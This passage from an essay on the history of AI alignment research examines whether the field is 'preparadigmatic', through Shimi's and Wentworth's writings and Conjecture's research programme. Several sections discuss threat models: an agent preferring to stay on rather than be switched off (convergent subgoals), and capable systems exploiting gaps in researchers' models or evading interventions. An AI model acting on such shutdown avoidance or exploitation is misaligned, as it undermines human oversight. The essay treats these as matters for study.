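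Shimi traced several of the field's quarrels to a failure to do this. Some machine learning researchers assumed that work using familiar scientific methods must be useful for alignment, and produced results that did not help and might make AI more capable. Other people dismissed Alignment Forum posts as not concrete or formal enough. Conversely, some critics rejected any experiment on current technology because they had decided that its results could not apply to future systems. Shimi had also met students who knew the field's vocabulary but had trouble contributing to it, and he blamed teaching that fit everything into a paradigm with only a few methods.

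Shimi uses "paradigm" in the essay only in that remark about teaching, and he never uses "preparadigmatic". His argument still supports the claim, because it explains why rival schools might persist. Franklin's school won over other electricians largely by explaining the Leyden jar, which any of them could examine. Alignment researchers could not examine the object they most cared about, so no school could win over the others in the same way.

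The argument does not prove that alignment has no paradigm, because people can agree on assumptions and methods even when they cannot experiment on their subject. It also counts against the prefix "pre-", because Shimi thought it close to impossible to find a single methodology for alignment and recommended using several permanently. The argument weakens as existing AI systems come closer to the ones Shimi had in mind, because researchers can then learn more by observing them.

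Readers of *On Solving Problems Before They Appear* also questioned how unusual alignment was. Adam Shai, an experimental neuroscientist, wrote that people in his field were not sure what the right questions were either. They drew inspiration from philosophy, theory, simple models and thought experiments, and they argued about whether any of their work explained how the brain works. Shimi agreed that many sciences use a wider range of strategies than their official method suggests, but he replied that neuroscientists at least have brains to study. He compared alignment to curing a human brain disease while having access only to the brains of very old species in our evolutionary lineage. Another reader, who had done doctoral work on the early universe, said that cosmologists also had to extrapolate far beyond what they could observe. The reader added that the cosmologists they knew relied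 on personal intuition and disagreed sharply about how to apply probability.

### Methods from theoretical computer science

Shimi looked for an alternative to experiment in theoretical computer science, the field he had trained in. Researchers there often need to learn something about a problem they cannot solve, and he thought three well-known arguments about AI risk worked similarly to their methods.

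The first was about convergent subgoals, which are aims that help with almost any final goal, such as staying in operation or acquiring resources. Nick Bostrom had argued that many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. Alex Turner and colleagues later proved a mathematical version of this. They represented a goal as an assignment of rewards to the states an agent can reach, or more generally as a probability distribution over such assignments, and considered every way of swapping the rewards among the states. They showed that in environments with certain symmetries, most of the swapped versions give the agent a reason to pursue a convergent subgoal.

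Suppose, for example, that an agent can either accept being switched off or stay on and then choose between two other final states, and that the three outcomes have rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order. Being switched off has the highest reward in two of the six possible orders, so in the other four the agent does best by staying on. Staying on is more often the best choice because it leaves more outcomes available, even though nothing in the example gives the agent a desire to survive.

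Shimi compared this argument to smoothed analysis, a method for judging how fast an algorithm is. Complexity theorists usually judge an algorithm by its worst case, the largest value of *T*(*x*) among inputs of a given size, where *T*(*x*) is the time it takes on input *x*. The simplex algorithm, which finds the best solution to a set of linear constraints, is impractically slow by this standard because its worst-case time grows exponentially, but in practice it runs quickly. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng suspected that the bad inputs were so rare that a slight change would turn them into easy ones. So they averaged *T*(*x* + *r*) over small random changes *r* to each input, and took the largest of those averages instead of the largest *T*(*x*).

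The bad inputs are like steep, narrow peaks in a flat landscape, so someone who aims at a peak but misses slightly lands on the plain. Shimi saw goals without convergent subgoals as similar peaks, except that people want to reach these and they are hard to hit. From the comparison, he also saw where a critic might attack the argument. People may not choose goals for AI systems at random, and might aim precisely at the peaks. They might also choose from a smaller set of goals in which the peaks are broader. Or the result might change if the mathematics allowed only small swaps of rewards, as smoothed analysis allows only small changes to the input, because Turner and colleagues had counted swaps of every size.

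Shimi's second argument concerned Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop tracking what it measures once someone tries hard to maximize it. For example, a person who puts on running shoes only to go running could measure their exercise by how often they put them on. If they tried to maximize that number, they would spend the day putting shoes on and taking them off. Alignment researchers cite the law to show how hard it is to specify what people want. But the law seems to require a fixed true objective, and what people want changes over time.

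Computer scientists deal with such cases by comparing the difficulty of problems. If a solution to problem A would also solve problem B, then A is at least as hard as B, and a proof that B is impossible applies to A as well. For example, someone who cannot run five kilometres cannot run a marathon. If a changing objective is harder to hit than a fixed one, then the difficulty that Goodhart's law reveals for fixed objectives also applies to changing ones. Shimi left open whether changing objectives really are harder. He argued that people who disagreed about the law's relevance could debate that question instead of whether humans have true values.

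The third example was Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, according to which an agent's competence does not determine its goals. Shimi compared it to the barriers in research on whether P equals NP, the open question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Complexity theorists have proved that three common techniques cannot answer this question by themselves, so they can quickly reject a proposed proof that uses nothing else. In the same way, the orthogonality thesis lets a reader reject any argument that an AI will want what people want merely because it is intelligent enough to understand them. A few exceptions to the thesis, such as goals that only a fairly competent agent could have, do not remove this barrier.

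These comparisons show that some of alignment's arguments have a recognisable form, which people from different schools can examine for weak points, but they do not give alignment a paradigm. In a long exchange in the comments, two such people remained far apart. One, an independent safety researcher who had worked on formal methods at Eindhoven University in the 1990s, objected that modern engineers do not design bridges by trial and error, but use mathematics to plan a structure before they build it. He recommended formal methods, in which a programmer states mathematically what a program must do and proves that it does it. He later listed more than a dozen papers that in his view had advanced AI safety in this way.

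Shimi had done his PhD in a formal methods laboratory and thought such methods completely irrelevant to alignment. He said researchers had needed two years to verify a single compiler, which is far simpler than an advanced AI. He also argued that stating what "aligned" means would be as hard as settling whether P equals NP. The other researcher answered that nobody needed to specify all human values at once, because they could prove one useful safety property at a time. He felt that the purely mathematical problems that interested him were nearly solved, so he had begun to look for other work, though he knew that Eliezer Yudkowsky saw no progress at all.

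Kuhn described frequent disagreement over methods in fields without a paradigm. Both men had training in formal methods, but one thought them well suited to AI safety and the other thought them irrelevant. Although this is only one exchange, it bears on the claim more directly than Shimi's comparisons with computer science do, because it shows two researchers disagreeing about which methods can make progress on alignment.

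### How a selection theorem could fail

Shimi made the October essay the first of five in *Epistemic Cookbook for Alignment*, a sequence that analyses the epistemic strategies of particular pieces of research. On the Alignment Forum, the opening essay scored 40 and drew nine comments. The other four scored between 5 and 33 and drew four comments in total, so the detailed analyses probably had few engaged readers. In 2022 he followed the sequence with *Becoming Stronger as Epistemologist*, a record of two months he spent training himself in such analysis, and *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment*, which he wrote at the company Conjecture.

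Shimi published the second essay in the sequence on 18 October 2021, a week after the first. In it he examined Wentworth's selection theorems, which are about what kind of agent a process such as evolution or training favours. He wanted to set out the steps by which people could use such a theorem to learn about real AI systems, so that critics would know where to look for mistakes. He did not argue from Kuhn in this essay.

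Some selection theorems assume a mechanism of selection, such as natural selection or the training of a neural network. Others assume only a criterion that the surviving agents meet. According to coherence theorems, for example, agents that never accept a combination of bets on which they are certain to lose must act as if they were maximizing expected utility. To apply a theorem of this type, a researcher has to explain why real agents would meet the criterion. Shimi also warned that someone could choose a criterion that already contained the desired conclusion.

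A theorem also makes an assumption about environments. Agents have to face enough different situations for selection to expose their weaknesses, and the coherence theorems need environments that can offer every bet that would exploit a flawed agent. A larger set of environments makes a theorem easier to prove but harder to apply, because each one is another condition the real world must satisfy. Shimi therefore recommended the smallest set that still allows a proof.

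A theorem's conclusion can describe an agent's behaviour or its internal structure. According to Shimi, the existing theorems described only behaviour, while Wentworth wanted theorems about structure, such as a proof that an agent must contain a separate model of the world. The technology that alignment researchers study does not yet exist, but with a structural theorem they would know something about how it will work inside and could predict more precisely how it might go wrong.

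A selection theorem could hold only for most agents, because selection will sometimes find an odd one that succeeds without the expected structure. Critics could attack the theorem by showing that selection easily finds many such agents, or that they are the majority. They could also accept the proof but show that real training doesn't work the way the proof assumes. Wentworth had suggested that training tends to find solutions that keep working when their details change slightly, and that these might mostly be modular, with separate parts for separate tasks. Researchers could begin to test this by training many networks and checking how often the successful ones are modular. The essay's only commenter listed Shimi's points of attack as potential experiments, and thought that selection theorems would make "a lot of empirical work on alignment and agency" possible.

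This is the closest Shimi came in 2021 to describing the kind of puzzle Kuhn associated with normal science, which has a definite question and recognised ways for an answer to fail. But the structural theorems were still only hoped for. Shimi also found a gap in the last step, where a researcher with an applicable theorem must work out what its abstract conclusion means for an actual system. He believed most applications of theorems to the real world went wrong there. He had seen others do this step and had done it himself, but he could not describe a reliable way to check the result and left this as an open problem.

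## What did John Wentworth's writing on agents add to the claim?

John Wentworth published the selection theorems programme on 28 September 2021, about three weeks before Shimi analysed it. Wentworth had quit his job as a data scientist in late 2018 and received his first research grant a year later. By the end of 2021 he had also published a guide for people who wanted to work the way he did, and a plan for solving alignment. In the programme he listed many things that nobody understood about agents, but he did not call the field preparadigmatic. He did so in the guide, where he based career advice on the claim, and in the plan, where he forecast when the field would stop being preparadigmatic.

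### What kind of thing is an agent?

In programming, a function's type signature states what kind of data goes in and what kind comes out. A function that counts the letters in a word, for example, takes text and returns a whole number. In *Selection Theorems* (2021), Wentworth asked what the type signature of an agent is. Theorists usually represent a goal as a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how much the agent wants it, but they differ over what counts as an outcome. Some theorems use the results of bets, while AI researchers often use states of the whole world or sequences of them. Wentworth thought human goals were instead about the things that appear in people's own models of the world.

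Wentworth divided the question into three parts. The last column of the table gives the answers that come with the coherence theorems, his main example.

| Part | Question | Answer in the coherence theorems |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | What are the agent's main components, and what data structure can stand for each? | A utility function and a probability distribution |
| Interfaces | What passes between the components, and between the agent and its environment? | Observations update the probabilities of bet outcomes, and the agent acts to maximize expected utility |
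| Embedding | How do these abstract components relate to the physical system? | The system behaves as if it had them |

A selection theorem assumes some of these answers, often tacitly, and derives others for the agents that selection favours in a broad class of environments. Many, including the coherence theorems, prove only that one strategy always does worse than another and leave the selection process implicit.

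### The Kelly criterion as an example

The Kelly criterion is a rule for how much to bet, and the theorem behind it is about selection in a direct sense. Suppose a gambler bets repeatedly at even odds with a 60% chance of winning, and stakes the same fraction *f* of current wealth each time. A win multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1 + *f* and a loss multiplies it by 1 − *f*. Since the results multiply, the long-run growth rate is the average change in the logarithm of wealth per bet:

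*g*(*f*) = 0.6 ln(1 + *f*) + 0.4 ln(1 − *f*)

This is largest at *f* = 0.2, where it is about 0.020, so a gambler who stakes 20% gains about 2% a bet. At *f* = 0.5 it is about −0.034, so a gambler who stakes half loses about 3.3% a bet, even though every bet is favourable. After three wins and two losses, for example, the first gambler has 1.2³ × 0.8² ≈ 1.11 times the starting amount, and the second has 1.5³ × 0.5² ≈ 0.84 times. After 100 bets with 60 wins, the first has about seven and a half times the starting amount and the second has about 3% of it.

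If many gamblers start with equal wealth and bet different fractions of it each time, those who stake close to 20% will almost certainly end up with nearly all the money. An observer can predict this without knowing what any of them wanted. A gambler who wanted the highest expected wealth would stake everything each time, which multiplies expected wealth by 1.2 per bet rather than 1.04. But that expectation comes from the rare gamblers who never lose, and only about 0.6% of those who stake everything would still have any money after ten bets. Wentworth similarly argued in *Some Existing Selection Theorems* (2021) that selection leaves agents who maximize the expected logarithm of wealth, even though the Kelly criterion gives nobody a philosophical reason to do so.

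The theorem assumes that the bets are sequential and independent, that the agent can stake up to its whole wealth, and that it affects its environment only through the bets. It implies part of a type signature, in which the agent acts on a probability distribution over changes in wealth and has log wealth as its utility.

A researcher cannot use the theorem to determine whether a successful AI system contains a model of the world, because a gambler who follows a note that says "stake a fifth" grows rich just as fast as one who calculates the odds. The theorem also does not cover environments that lack something like money. Even the reason for following the Kelly rule is disputed. *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility* argues that the best case for the rule depends on the gambler having logarithmic utility. A person could accept this objection to the rule as advice and still predict which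 gamblers will end up rich.

The coherence theorems have a different gap, which Wentworth found by applying them to financial markets. Economists had already shown that an ideal market need not act like a single agent that maximizes expected utility, although the theorems imply that it should, because nobody can reliably extract free money from it. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a podcast interview from May 2022, he described traders who together hold 100 shares each of Apple and Google, and later 150 of each. The rate at which they will then swap one stock for the other depends on their earlier trades. If those trades enriched people who like Apple, the market will value Apple more highly. The theorems tacitly assume that an agent's preferences do not depend on its history. Wentworth suggested treating such a system as a committee of utility maximizers, but had proved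 this only for cases without uncertainty.

A later essay, *There Are No Coherence Theorems*, rejects the usual description of these results. AI safety writers often cite theorems to show that an agent is liable to pursue a strategy that some other available strategy beats if it can't be represented as maximizing expected utility. According to the essay, no theorem shows this. If so, the programme's most familiar example was less secure than it looked in 2021.

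### A list of unknowns and an offer to share the work

*Selection Theorems* and its two follow-ups, *Some Existing Selection Theorems* and *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?* (2021), matter to the history of the claim because they list what is unknown and propose shared work. Wentworth does not use the word "preparadigmatic" in the body of any of the three posts.

The unknowns include which physical things the variables in an agent's world model refer to, what its goals take as inputs, and whether a system that behaves like an agent must be built like one inside. Rohin Shah asked in the comments how selection theorems would help solve alignment. Wentworth replied that researchers did not know what kind of thing human values are, so they did not know what they were trying to align an AI with. They also did not know what to look for inside a trained system when checking it for unwanted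 goals. This supports the view that alignment lacked puzzles in Kuhn's sense, because researchers need some agreement on what would count as finding a network's goals before they can make finding them a puzzle.

Wentworth proposed that many people could work on these questions from different angles "within a unified framework", without duplicating each other's work or first reading most of the alignment literature. He suggested that a researcher could start by applying a known theorem to a real system and fixing whatever failed, as he had done with markets, or by combining two theorems. Someone who knew biology might start from the observation that immobile organisms do not usually develop brains, and try to prove something similar about agents in general. He expected the results to eventually merge into a few fundamental theorems of agency.

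Wentworth's programme met one of Kuhn's conditions for a first paradigm, because it left its followers plenty to do. But it lacked an achievement that could draw people away from rival schools. In 2021 it consisted of some conjectures and older theorems with known defects.

The most developed conjecture, which Shimi also discussed, is about modularity. Wentworth called a design that keeps working after small changes a "broad" optimum, and argued that modular designs should be broad. For example, if many genes each affect only one organ, many mutations will leave the rest of the organism intact.

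He supported this with a calculation that seems to point the other way. For a system with two parameters, he measured the breadth of a peak in performance by the determinant *ab* − *c*², where *a* and *b* are the curvatures along each parameter and *c* is the interaction between them. Because the determinant falls as the interaction grows, he concluded that peaks are broadest when the interaction is small. But a smaller determinant means a broader peak. If *a* and *b* are both −1, raising *c* from 0 to 0.9 lowers the determinant from 1 to 0.19 and more than doubles the size of the region of nearly optimal settings. His verbal arguments do not depend on this calculation. A commenter, Charlie Steiner, raised a separate doubt from biology. He thought animal bodies might have evolved to be modular because this lets a small mutation make a large but harmless change, such as an extra body segment,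 rather than because it keeps changes small.

Anyone who knows calculus or biology can assess these objections, whatever their school of alignment. To that extent, the programme offered common ground. But its standards of proof and evidence came from older sciences, and alignment researchers still had to agree that modularity was worth studying.

Steiner also questioned whether agents have a single correct type signature. He might model people's beliefs as a set of propositions for one purpose and as probabilities for another, and he expected researchers to choose whatever form suited their purpose. Wentworth answered that a system may not fit the form a researcher wants. If a prediction has two separate peaks, for example, a single best estimate with a margin of error will mislead readers. If Steiner was right, alignment researchers could go on using several frames indefinitely, and the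 variety would not show that they had yet to discover the right one.

Other readers were more favourable. Shah thought this programme more useful than other types of alignment research he had seen proposed, though he was more excited by research on particular routes to advanced AI. DragonGod, who later wrote a long review in the comments, called it the most promising paradigm in agent foundations, but doubted that "agent" was the right concept. Large language models that have only learned to predict text are powerful and do not fit the usual picture of an agent, so theorems about agents might not apply to the systems that matter. Linda Linsefors offered her own result on how certain learning algorithms behave when outcomes depend on an agent's probabilities as well as its action, and Wentworth welcomed it as a selection theorem. But about two years after the post, Thomas Kwa commented that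 he had not seen much research on selection theorems since, and wondered whether the work was too hard for the state of the field.

### "Preparadigmicity" as career advice

Wentworth made the claim itself on 19 November 2021, in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, a guide for people with strong technical skills who might want to live on grants and set their own research agenda. In an early section headed "Preparadigmicity", he argues that alignment suits independent researchers because people do not understand its problems and lack both answers and "the right frames for thinking about the problems". Like Shimi, he points out that alignment is mostly a problem that has not happened yet, about technology that does not exist yet. Finding the right paradigm is therefore part of a researcher's job, and someone who is not committed to an existing agenda is well placed to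 look for one.

Wentworth then quotes Kuhn's passage about the rival writers on optics before Newton, one of Kuhn's examples of a field without a paradigm, and says that it "very much applies to alignment research". Shimi had compared alignment with complexity theory, which had a paradigm.

Most of the guide's practical advice follows from the comparison:

- Researchers must explain their frames, tools and strategy at length, because they cannot assume that readers share them. They need to do this to get useful comments on their work, and also to get paid.
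- They should read a good deal of other people's informal writing, to learn which strategies have failed and enough jargon to make themselves understood.
- They should decide for themselves which problems are most important and how to solve them. Wentworth thought that the most common mistake of newcomers was to have no model of what was holding alignment back.
- They should use knowledge that others in the field lack. He himself drew on systems biology, economics, statistical mechanics and chaos theory.

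Wentworth encouraged more reading than MIRI had in its 2019 guide for local groups, although both wanted newcomers to form their own view of the problem. His readers also had to persuade strangers, including the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund, which he considered the best source of grants. He passed on one manager's view that an applicant usually needs an exceptionally clear application, a reference from someone the managers trust, or public writing that shows an understanding of the problem. He expected most newcomers to rely on public writing.

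Wentworth's evidence for the lack of agreement was mostly his own experience. He warned that many people disagreed with some of the texts he recommended, and invited readers to suggest others. He wrote that a big debate over the list would at least demonstrate how much everybody disagreed, and reminded readers that he had warned them the field was preparadigmatic. One commenter replied that he had never read the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays, which the guide comes close to requiring, and had no plans to. Disagreement over a reading list is relevant because Kuhn thought that students in a mature science learn from the same textbooks. But such disagreement is also easy to find among teachers in fields that have a paradigm, and the guide does not compare alignment with any of those fields.

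The advice could also help create the condition it describes. A newcomer who follows it will avoid existing agendas, choose unusual tools and publish a long explanation of a personal strategy. If enough newcomers do this, the forums will fill with writing that resembles the books of Kuhn's early opticians, partly because funders and the guide encouraged it. That writing would then be weaker evidence that the subject itself requires people to go back to its foundations.

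In the same section, Wentworth also used "paradigm" in two senses, first for the *right* frames and later for a set of *shared* frames. Kuhn's account requires only that the frames be shared, so Kuhn could count Newton's theory of light as a paradigm even though later physicists rejected it. If alignment researchers all agreed on a mistaken approach, their field would have a paradigm in Kuhn's sense but not in Wentworth's first sense. Wentworth's argument that the existing frames are inadequate therefore cannot show that researchers disagree about them.

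In the comments, an advocate of academic research accepted that many people considered AI safety preparadigmatic but drew the opposite lesson. He thought researchers should make the field paradigmatic by solving concrete technical problems to a standard outsiders could judge, and he feared they would spend too long on research agendas. He knew of established researchers in another field who stayed away because they found progress in AI safety hard to measure. Another independent researcher warned that the forums might be less open to new frames than the guide suggested. People there might discuss only their preferred sub-problems and styles of work, and a good new idea might get little response.

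Wentworth gave some evidence of agreement when a reader asked how to find out quickly whether he was suited to the work. He replied that everybody disagreed about the quality of research, but he also described a conversation with Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, about how each of them would judge grant applications. They held very different views of what mattered most and expected to rank the applications differently, but they thought they would mostly agree on which ones deserved money at all, because each would accept a project that made sense on the other's view. They were speculating, since they had not compared actual judgements. If they were right, researchers with rival views already shared a minimum standard for useful work, even though they disagreed about which work was best.

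### What Wentworth meant by "fundamentally confused"

In December 2021 Wentworth set out his strategy in *The Plan*. He planned to sort out "fundamental confusions about agency" first, and then build an AI that correctly learns human values. He gave this a better than even chance of working in time, although his median estimate was that human-level AI would arrive in 10 to 15 years.

Wentworth also explained what he meant by fundamental confusion, which makes the claim easier to test. He meant that researchers did not know which questions were most important, which approximations worked, what they could safely ignore, or how to divide the problem into smaller ones. They could make up answers, but he expected these to fail in new cases. For example, an approximation might work for one class of neural networks but not for the next design. People who put satellites into orbit, by contrast, know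 the main sub-problems and can be fairly confident that the same approach will work for the next launch.

For the same reason, Wentworth did not expect trial and error to solve alignment. Engineers can improve a glider's range indefinitely without getting meaningfully closer to the Moon. Similarly, researchers who improve an AI system's score on some measure of alignment may make no progress if the measure is wrong. He still valued experiments that could clarify a basic concept. He wanted a "thermometer" for abstractions, a tool that would reliably detect which high-level concepts, such as "tree", a trained network uses.

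Wentworth's examples of open questions included whether the bacterium *E. coli* is an agent, and if so, what it wants and how it models the world. To reach sugar, the bacterium keeps swimming while the concentration rises. When the concentration falls, it stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction. Biologists describe this as gathering information and making decisions, but their mathematical models contain only chemical reactions and feedback. Nobody had a general method for deriving the bacterium's goal from those reactions, and Wentworth saw the same gap between the numbers in a neural network and statements about what the network is trying to do.

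These examples show a gap in knowledge more clearly than a division into schools. Wentworth's criticism of MIRI is evidence of division. He considered MIRI the best organization for this type of work but thought it had asked the wrong questions in the wrong ways. To study agents that copy themselves, MIRI had asked how one proof system could trust its successor. Wentworth saw the same problem as a simple model of evolution, which he could have checked against real organisms. So even within agent foundations, two groups with similar aims disagreed about which phenomena should guide the theory, much as Kuhn's opticians did.

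In *The Plan*, Wentworth also wrote that he expected work on agency and alignment to move within about five years from "a basically-preparadigmatic state", in which people do not know what to ask or which tools to use, to a basically paradigmatic one with a general roadmap and toolset. He based the figure on the apparent rate of progress and a gut feeling. One route to a paradigm was his thermometer for abstractions, which he hoped would let people answer conceptual questions by measurement. Another was a few major selection theorems confirmed by experiment.

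Wentworth added that he at least expected to have a workable paradigm himself, but was less sure whether anyone else would adopt it. For Kuhn, adoption is decisive because a paradigm belongs to a community. A private framework, however good, would leave the field preparadigmatic until other researchers began to work from it.

### Core problems and convergence

In May 2022, AXRP podcast host Daniel Filan asked Wentworth which parts of alignment suited independent research. Wentworth answered that most of the substantive research at the time suited it. He said the nonprofit Redwood Research and the AI company Anthropic were doing mildly interesting work but were not even trying to solve the core problems. He expected independent research to lose its advantage as the field became more paradigmatic. He said some parts of the field already allowed "more paradigmatic things", and that an organization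 made more sense for those.

That concession limits the claim to part of alignment. Wentworth defined work on the core problems as work that might reveal which questions researchers need to ask, so the core is preparadigmatic by definition. An organization with clear questions and agreed methods would not count against the claim, because its work would fall outside the core. Someone at Redwood or Anthropic who thought their own problems were central could reject the description without disputing any fact Wentworth mentioned.

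Filan also asked why many people who had followed MIRI's work, including some of its own employees, did not share its view of the core problems. Wentworth compared research to exploring the possible moves in a game. He said most people in the field were new and had not looked far enough ahead to see the main obstacles, but in his experience they tended towards a similar view the longer they stayed. He pointed out that he, Scott Garrabrant of MIRI and Paul Christiano had started from very different places and were now all working on roughly the same question of what abstraction is and where human concepts come from.

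If researchers from rival schools were converging, the field was moving towards a paradigm. But Wentworth chose the three examples, and he was one of them. In his explanation, people who disagree have not yet thought far enough, so their disagreement is hard to count as evidence against convergence.

Wentworth described the skills for "pre-paradigmatic research" as hard to put into words and easier to learn by working beside someone who has them. While doing mathematics with his apprentice, he asked what picture the apprentice had in mind for the formula he had just written. The apprentice had none, so they practised, and Wentworth noticed a clear improvement within a week or two. But Kuhn thought that scientists in mature fields also learn much of their trade from worked examples rather than explicit rules. Wentworth himself said that physicists pass on such skills, so the need for an apprenticeship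 does not distinguish alignment from physics.

The best sign of progress Wentworth gave was a team he was mentoring on modularity at AI Safety Camp, a programme for new researchers. The team's theorists proposed a definition of modularity, other members tested it on a neural network, and when it failed the theorists tried again. Wentworth was pleased with how quickly this went and said the team had a reasonably clear idea of what success would look like. This resembles Kuhn's puzzle-solving on a small scale, although the team did not yet have a satisfactory definition. Researchers usually measured modularity by how a network's connections cluster, but Wentworth thought the right measure would concern how information flows between its parts. He said a theorem about the wrong concept would need strong assumptions and prove little.

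Wentworth told Filan that "selection theorems" had been a bad name. The programme was meant to give many people a clear way to contribute, but he now called it a stopgap and did not expect it to lead to a paradigm. He put more hope in a theory of natural abstractions, the high-level concepts that many different minds would find useful because of how the world is structured. He thought that if people had a clear account of what makes an abstraction good, they could look for good abstractions of agency or optimization and know when they had found one.

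### How Wentworth revised the plan

By December 2022 Wentworth thought theory had advanced considerably faster than he had expected, but putting it into practice had gone slightly slower. In *The Plan − 2022 Update* (2022) he wrote that an attempt to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a simple simulated world, "basically did not work", while a related method had worked quite well on a network that generates images. He had also stopped treating human values as the fixed target for alignment. He now thought the choice of target depended on what an AI system's internal concepts could express, and that this was a question for experiment.

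Wentworth now had a particular paradigm in mind, which involved decoding the internal language of neural networks and stating human aims in that language. If the field converged on it, he expected a strong chance that the major AI companies would follow. When a reader asked what part of Garrabrant's work supported the claim that the three researchers had converged, Wentworth replied that Garrabrant had not published much on the subject, and that he knew of it partly from talking to him. Part of the evidence was therefore available only to people who had been in the conversation, as with Shimi's first reports of the word "paradigmatic".

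Wentworth still began *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023) with the need to sort out fundamental confusions about agency and abstraction, and in *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) he said the plan had not changed much since. His main result in between was a theory of "natural latents". In a box of gas, collisions between molecules soon destroy almost all information about how each molecule was moving. Only the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume remain useful for prediction. An observer can estimate the energy from many different small regions of the gas. A natural latent is information that is repeated across the parts of a system in this way and also accounts for how those parts are related. Any observer, whether human, alien or machine, should find this information useful.

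He called natural latents a major foothold on the problem, and arguably the only rigorous one so far. He did not know what the next foothold would be, calling the search "wide open, very exploratory". He still lacked, for example, a general account of how to represent the information that natural latents pick out, or of the laws that connect one high-level quantity with another. By then four of the about five years in his forecast had passed. One commenter thought he was progressing much more slowly than his earlier estimates implied, and blamed his method of going straight from a few examples to a general theory. The commenter, who had stopped following the research in detail in 2024, recommended Francis Bacon's slower approach of first collecting many particular observations.

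## How did Conjecture build a research programme on the claim?

Adam Shimi spent much of 2022 trying to get other people to look for new frames, while Wentworth looked for the right one himself. Shimi had argued in 2021 that alignment was not paradigmatic. At Conjecture, a new company in London, he now led a small epistemology team and ran Refine, a three-month incubator for people who wanted to start their own lines of alignment research. Both projects were based on the assumption that nobody yet knew how best to approach alignment. But Shimi rarely used Kuhn's word in his essays about them, and when he discussed Kuhn he mostly disagreed with him.

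### A company with an epistemology team

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded Conjecture in March 2022 with five early employees. Most of the group came from EleutherAI, a collective that built open language models, or had been independent researchers like Shimi. In its launch announcement of 8 April, Conjecture (2022) described itself as a for-profit company backed by venture capital and planned research in three areas. It wanted to understand language models as simulators of the processes that produce text, rather than as agents with goals. It also wanted interpretability methods that would still work on very large models. The third area, "History and philosophy of alignment", involved mapping the field's approaches, translating between them, revisiting ideas that researchers had dropped too soon, and proposing new ones.

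Conjecture hoped this historical work would make alignment "even more pluralist while still remaining productive" and put the field's "current paradigms and assumptions" into perspective. "Paradigms" here means something like "approaches". Taken literally, the word implies that alignment already had several paradigms, which is hard to reconcile with calling the field preparadigmatic in the sense of Kuhn's 1962 book.

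In his 2021 framing, Shimi had asked researchers to define both "AIs" and "well-behaved". Conjecture had largely settled on a definition of "AIs". It expected AGI soon, and thought the first such system would probably use the machine-learning designs and training methods of the time.

The epistemology team consisted of Shimi, Lucas Teixeira and Daniel Clothiaux. The day after the launch, Shimi published *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers* (2022), in which he wrote that he would not bet on any current alignment proposal but still thought the field was making progress. He argued that research often advances when people build on ideas that look unpromising. Copernicus's system, for instance, at first predicted the observations less well than Ptolemy's. Astronomers before Copernicus already had a paradigm, so the example does not concern Kuhn's pre-paradigm stage, and its lesson could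 apply to any science.

### Six assumptions that might fail

*Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment* (June 2022) is Shimi's fullest account of why alignment is hard to study. He took the term "epistemological vigilance" from the French sociologists Bourdieu, Chamboredon and Passeron, who had borrowed it from the philosopher Gaston Bachelard. It means constantly bringing hidden assumptions into the open. Without this vigilance, a sociologist might invent three categories, ask children to sort their games into them, and then treat the result as proof that the categories are real.

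Shimi listed six assumptions that scientists and engineers usually make without noticing, and gave a reason to doubt that each one holds in alignment. He had already raised the doubts about direct access and iteration in 2021.

| Assumption | Reason for doubt in alignment | A field with a similar difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Boundedness: researchers can estimate limits on what they must deal with | Nobody knew a limit, short of the laws of physics, on how far an AI system could change the world before anyone could interrupt it | Distributed computing, where a message may take any length of time |
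| Direct access: they can experiment on the thing itself | The systems in question did not exist yet | Geology and archaeology |
| Iteration: they can safely fail and try again | The first failure might be a catastrophe | Prevention of nuclear war |
| Relaxed ergodicity: they can predict a system's future by averaging over what it might do now | A system that pursues an aim strongly makes improbable outcomes probable | The social sciences |
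| Closedness: they can study the thing in isolation | A capable system could exploit whatever the researchers left out of their model | Computer security, where an attacker can use a processor's power consumption |
| Newtonian reaction: an intervention has a simple, predictable effect | The system may reach the same result by another route | Cancer research, where a tumour may adapt if treatment blocks only some signalling pathways |

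Some of these difficulties make others worse. For example, trial and error is unsafe if nobody can limit the damage from a first failure.

Shimi hoped the list of six doubts would help people find exactly where they disagreed. He did not ask readers to accept all six, and thought the real mistake was to rely on an assumption without considering it. In an appendix he gave Conjecture's own view that every assumption would fail by default. Researchers would then have to solve the problem without each assumption or find a way to make it true, for example by enforcing a limit on what an AI system can do.

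The main text of the essay does not use the word "paradigm". Like Shimi's 2021 essay on method, it supports the claim only indirectly, since geologists and theorists of distributed computing face such difficulties and still have settled methods. Shimi thought alignment was unique in facing all six difficulties together, but he did not argue that the combination prevents researchers from agreeing. If they had all accepted his list, they would have agreed on why the problem is hard, but the list would not have given them puzzles they could solve.

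### From missing solutions to new researchers

Shimi announced Refine on 15 April 2022 and explained its rationale on 20 July, in *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022). He expected many of the existing approaches to be productive mistakes, but none looked likely to yield a full solution, especially if little time remained.

In his reading of the history of science, when evidence is hard to obtain, important discoveries tend to come from scraps of evidence that many different approaches turn up, rather than from a lone genius who sees through the irrelevant details. Someone may unify these scraps later. He pointed readers to Hasok Chang's *Is Water H2O?*, on electrolysis and the early theory of atoms, and to Adrian Currie's *Rock, Bone, and Ruin*. He took the six doubtful assumptions as reason to think that alignment was such a case, and concluded that the field needed many more people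 attacking the problem from very different angles.

Most new angles come from conceptual researchers, who work on how to frame the problem and its possible solutions. Shimi saw three obstacles to producing more of them:

- Newcomers mostly learned from established conceptual researchers, and so absorbed their mentors' picture of the problem. Shimi called these "ontological commitments". Someone who has them finds it hard to explore a vastly different approach.
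- Many people had mistaken ideas about the entry requirements. They thought a beginner had to know all the earlier literature, master mathematics and philosophy, or have a background in machine learning. Shimi replied that the field "has more breadth than depth", so a few key ideas mattered more than complete knowledge.
- People who started alone got almost no feedback. The Alignment Forum provided little even to established researchers, and a beginner usually had no colleagues to ask.

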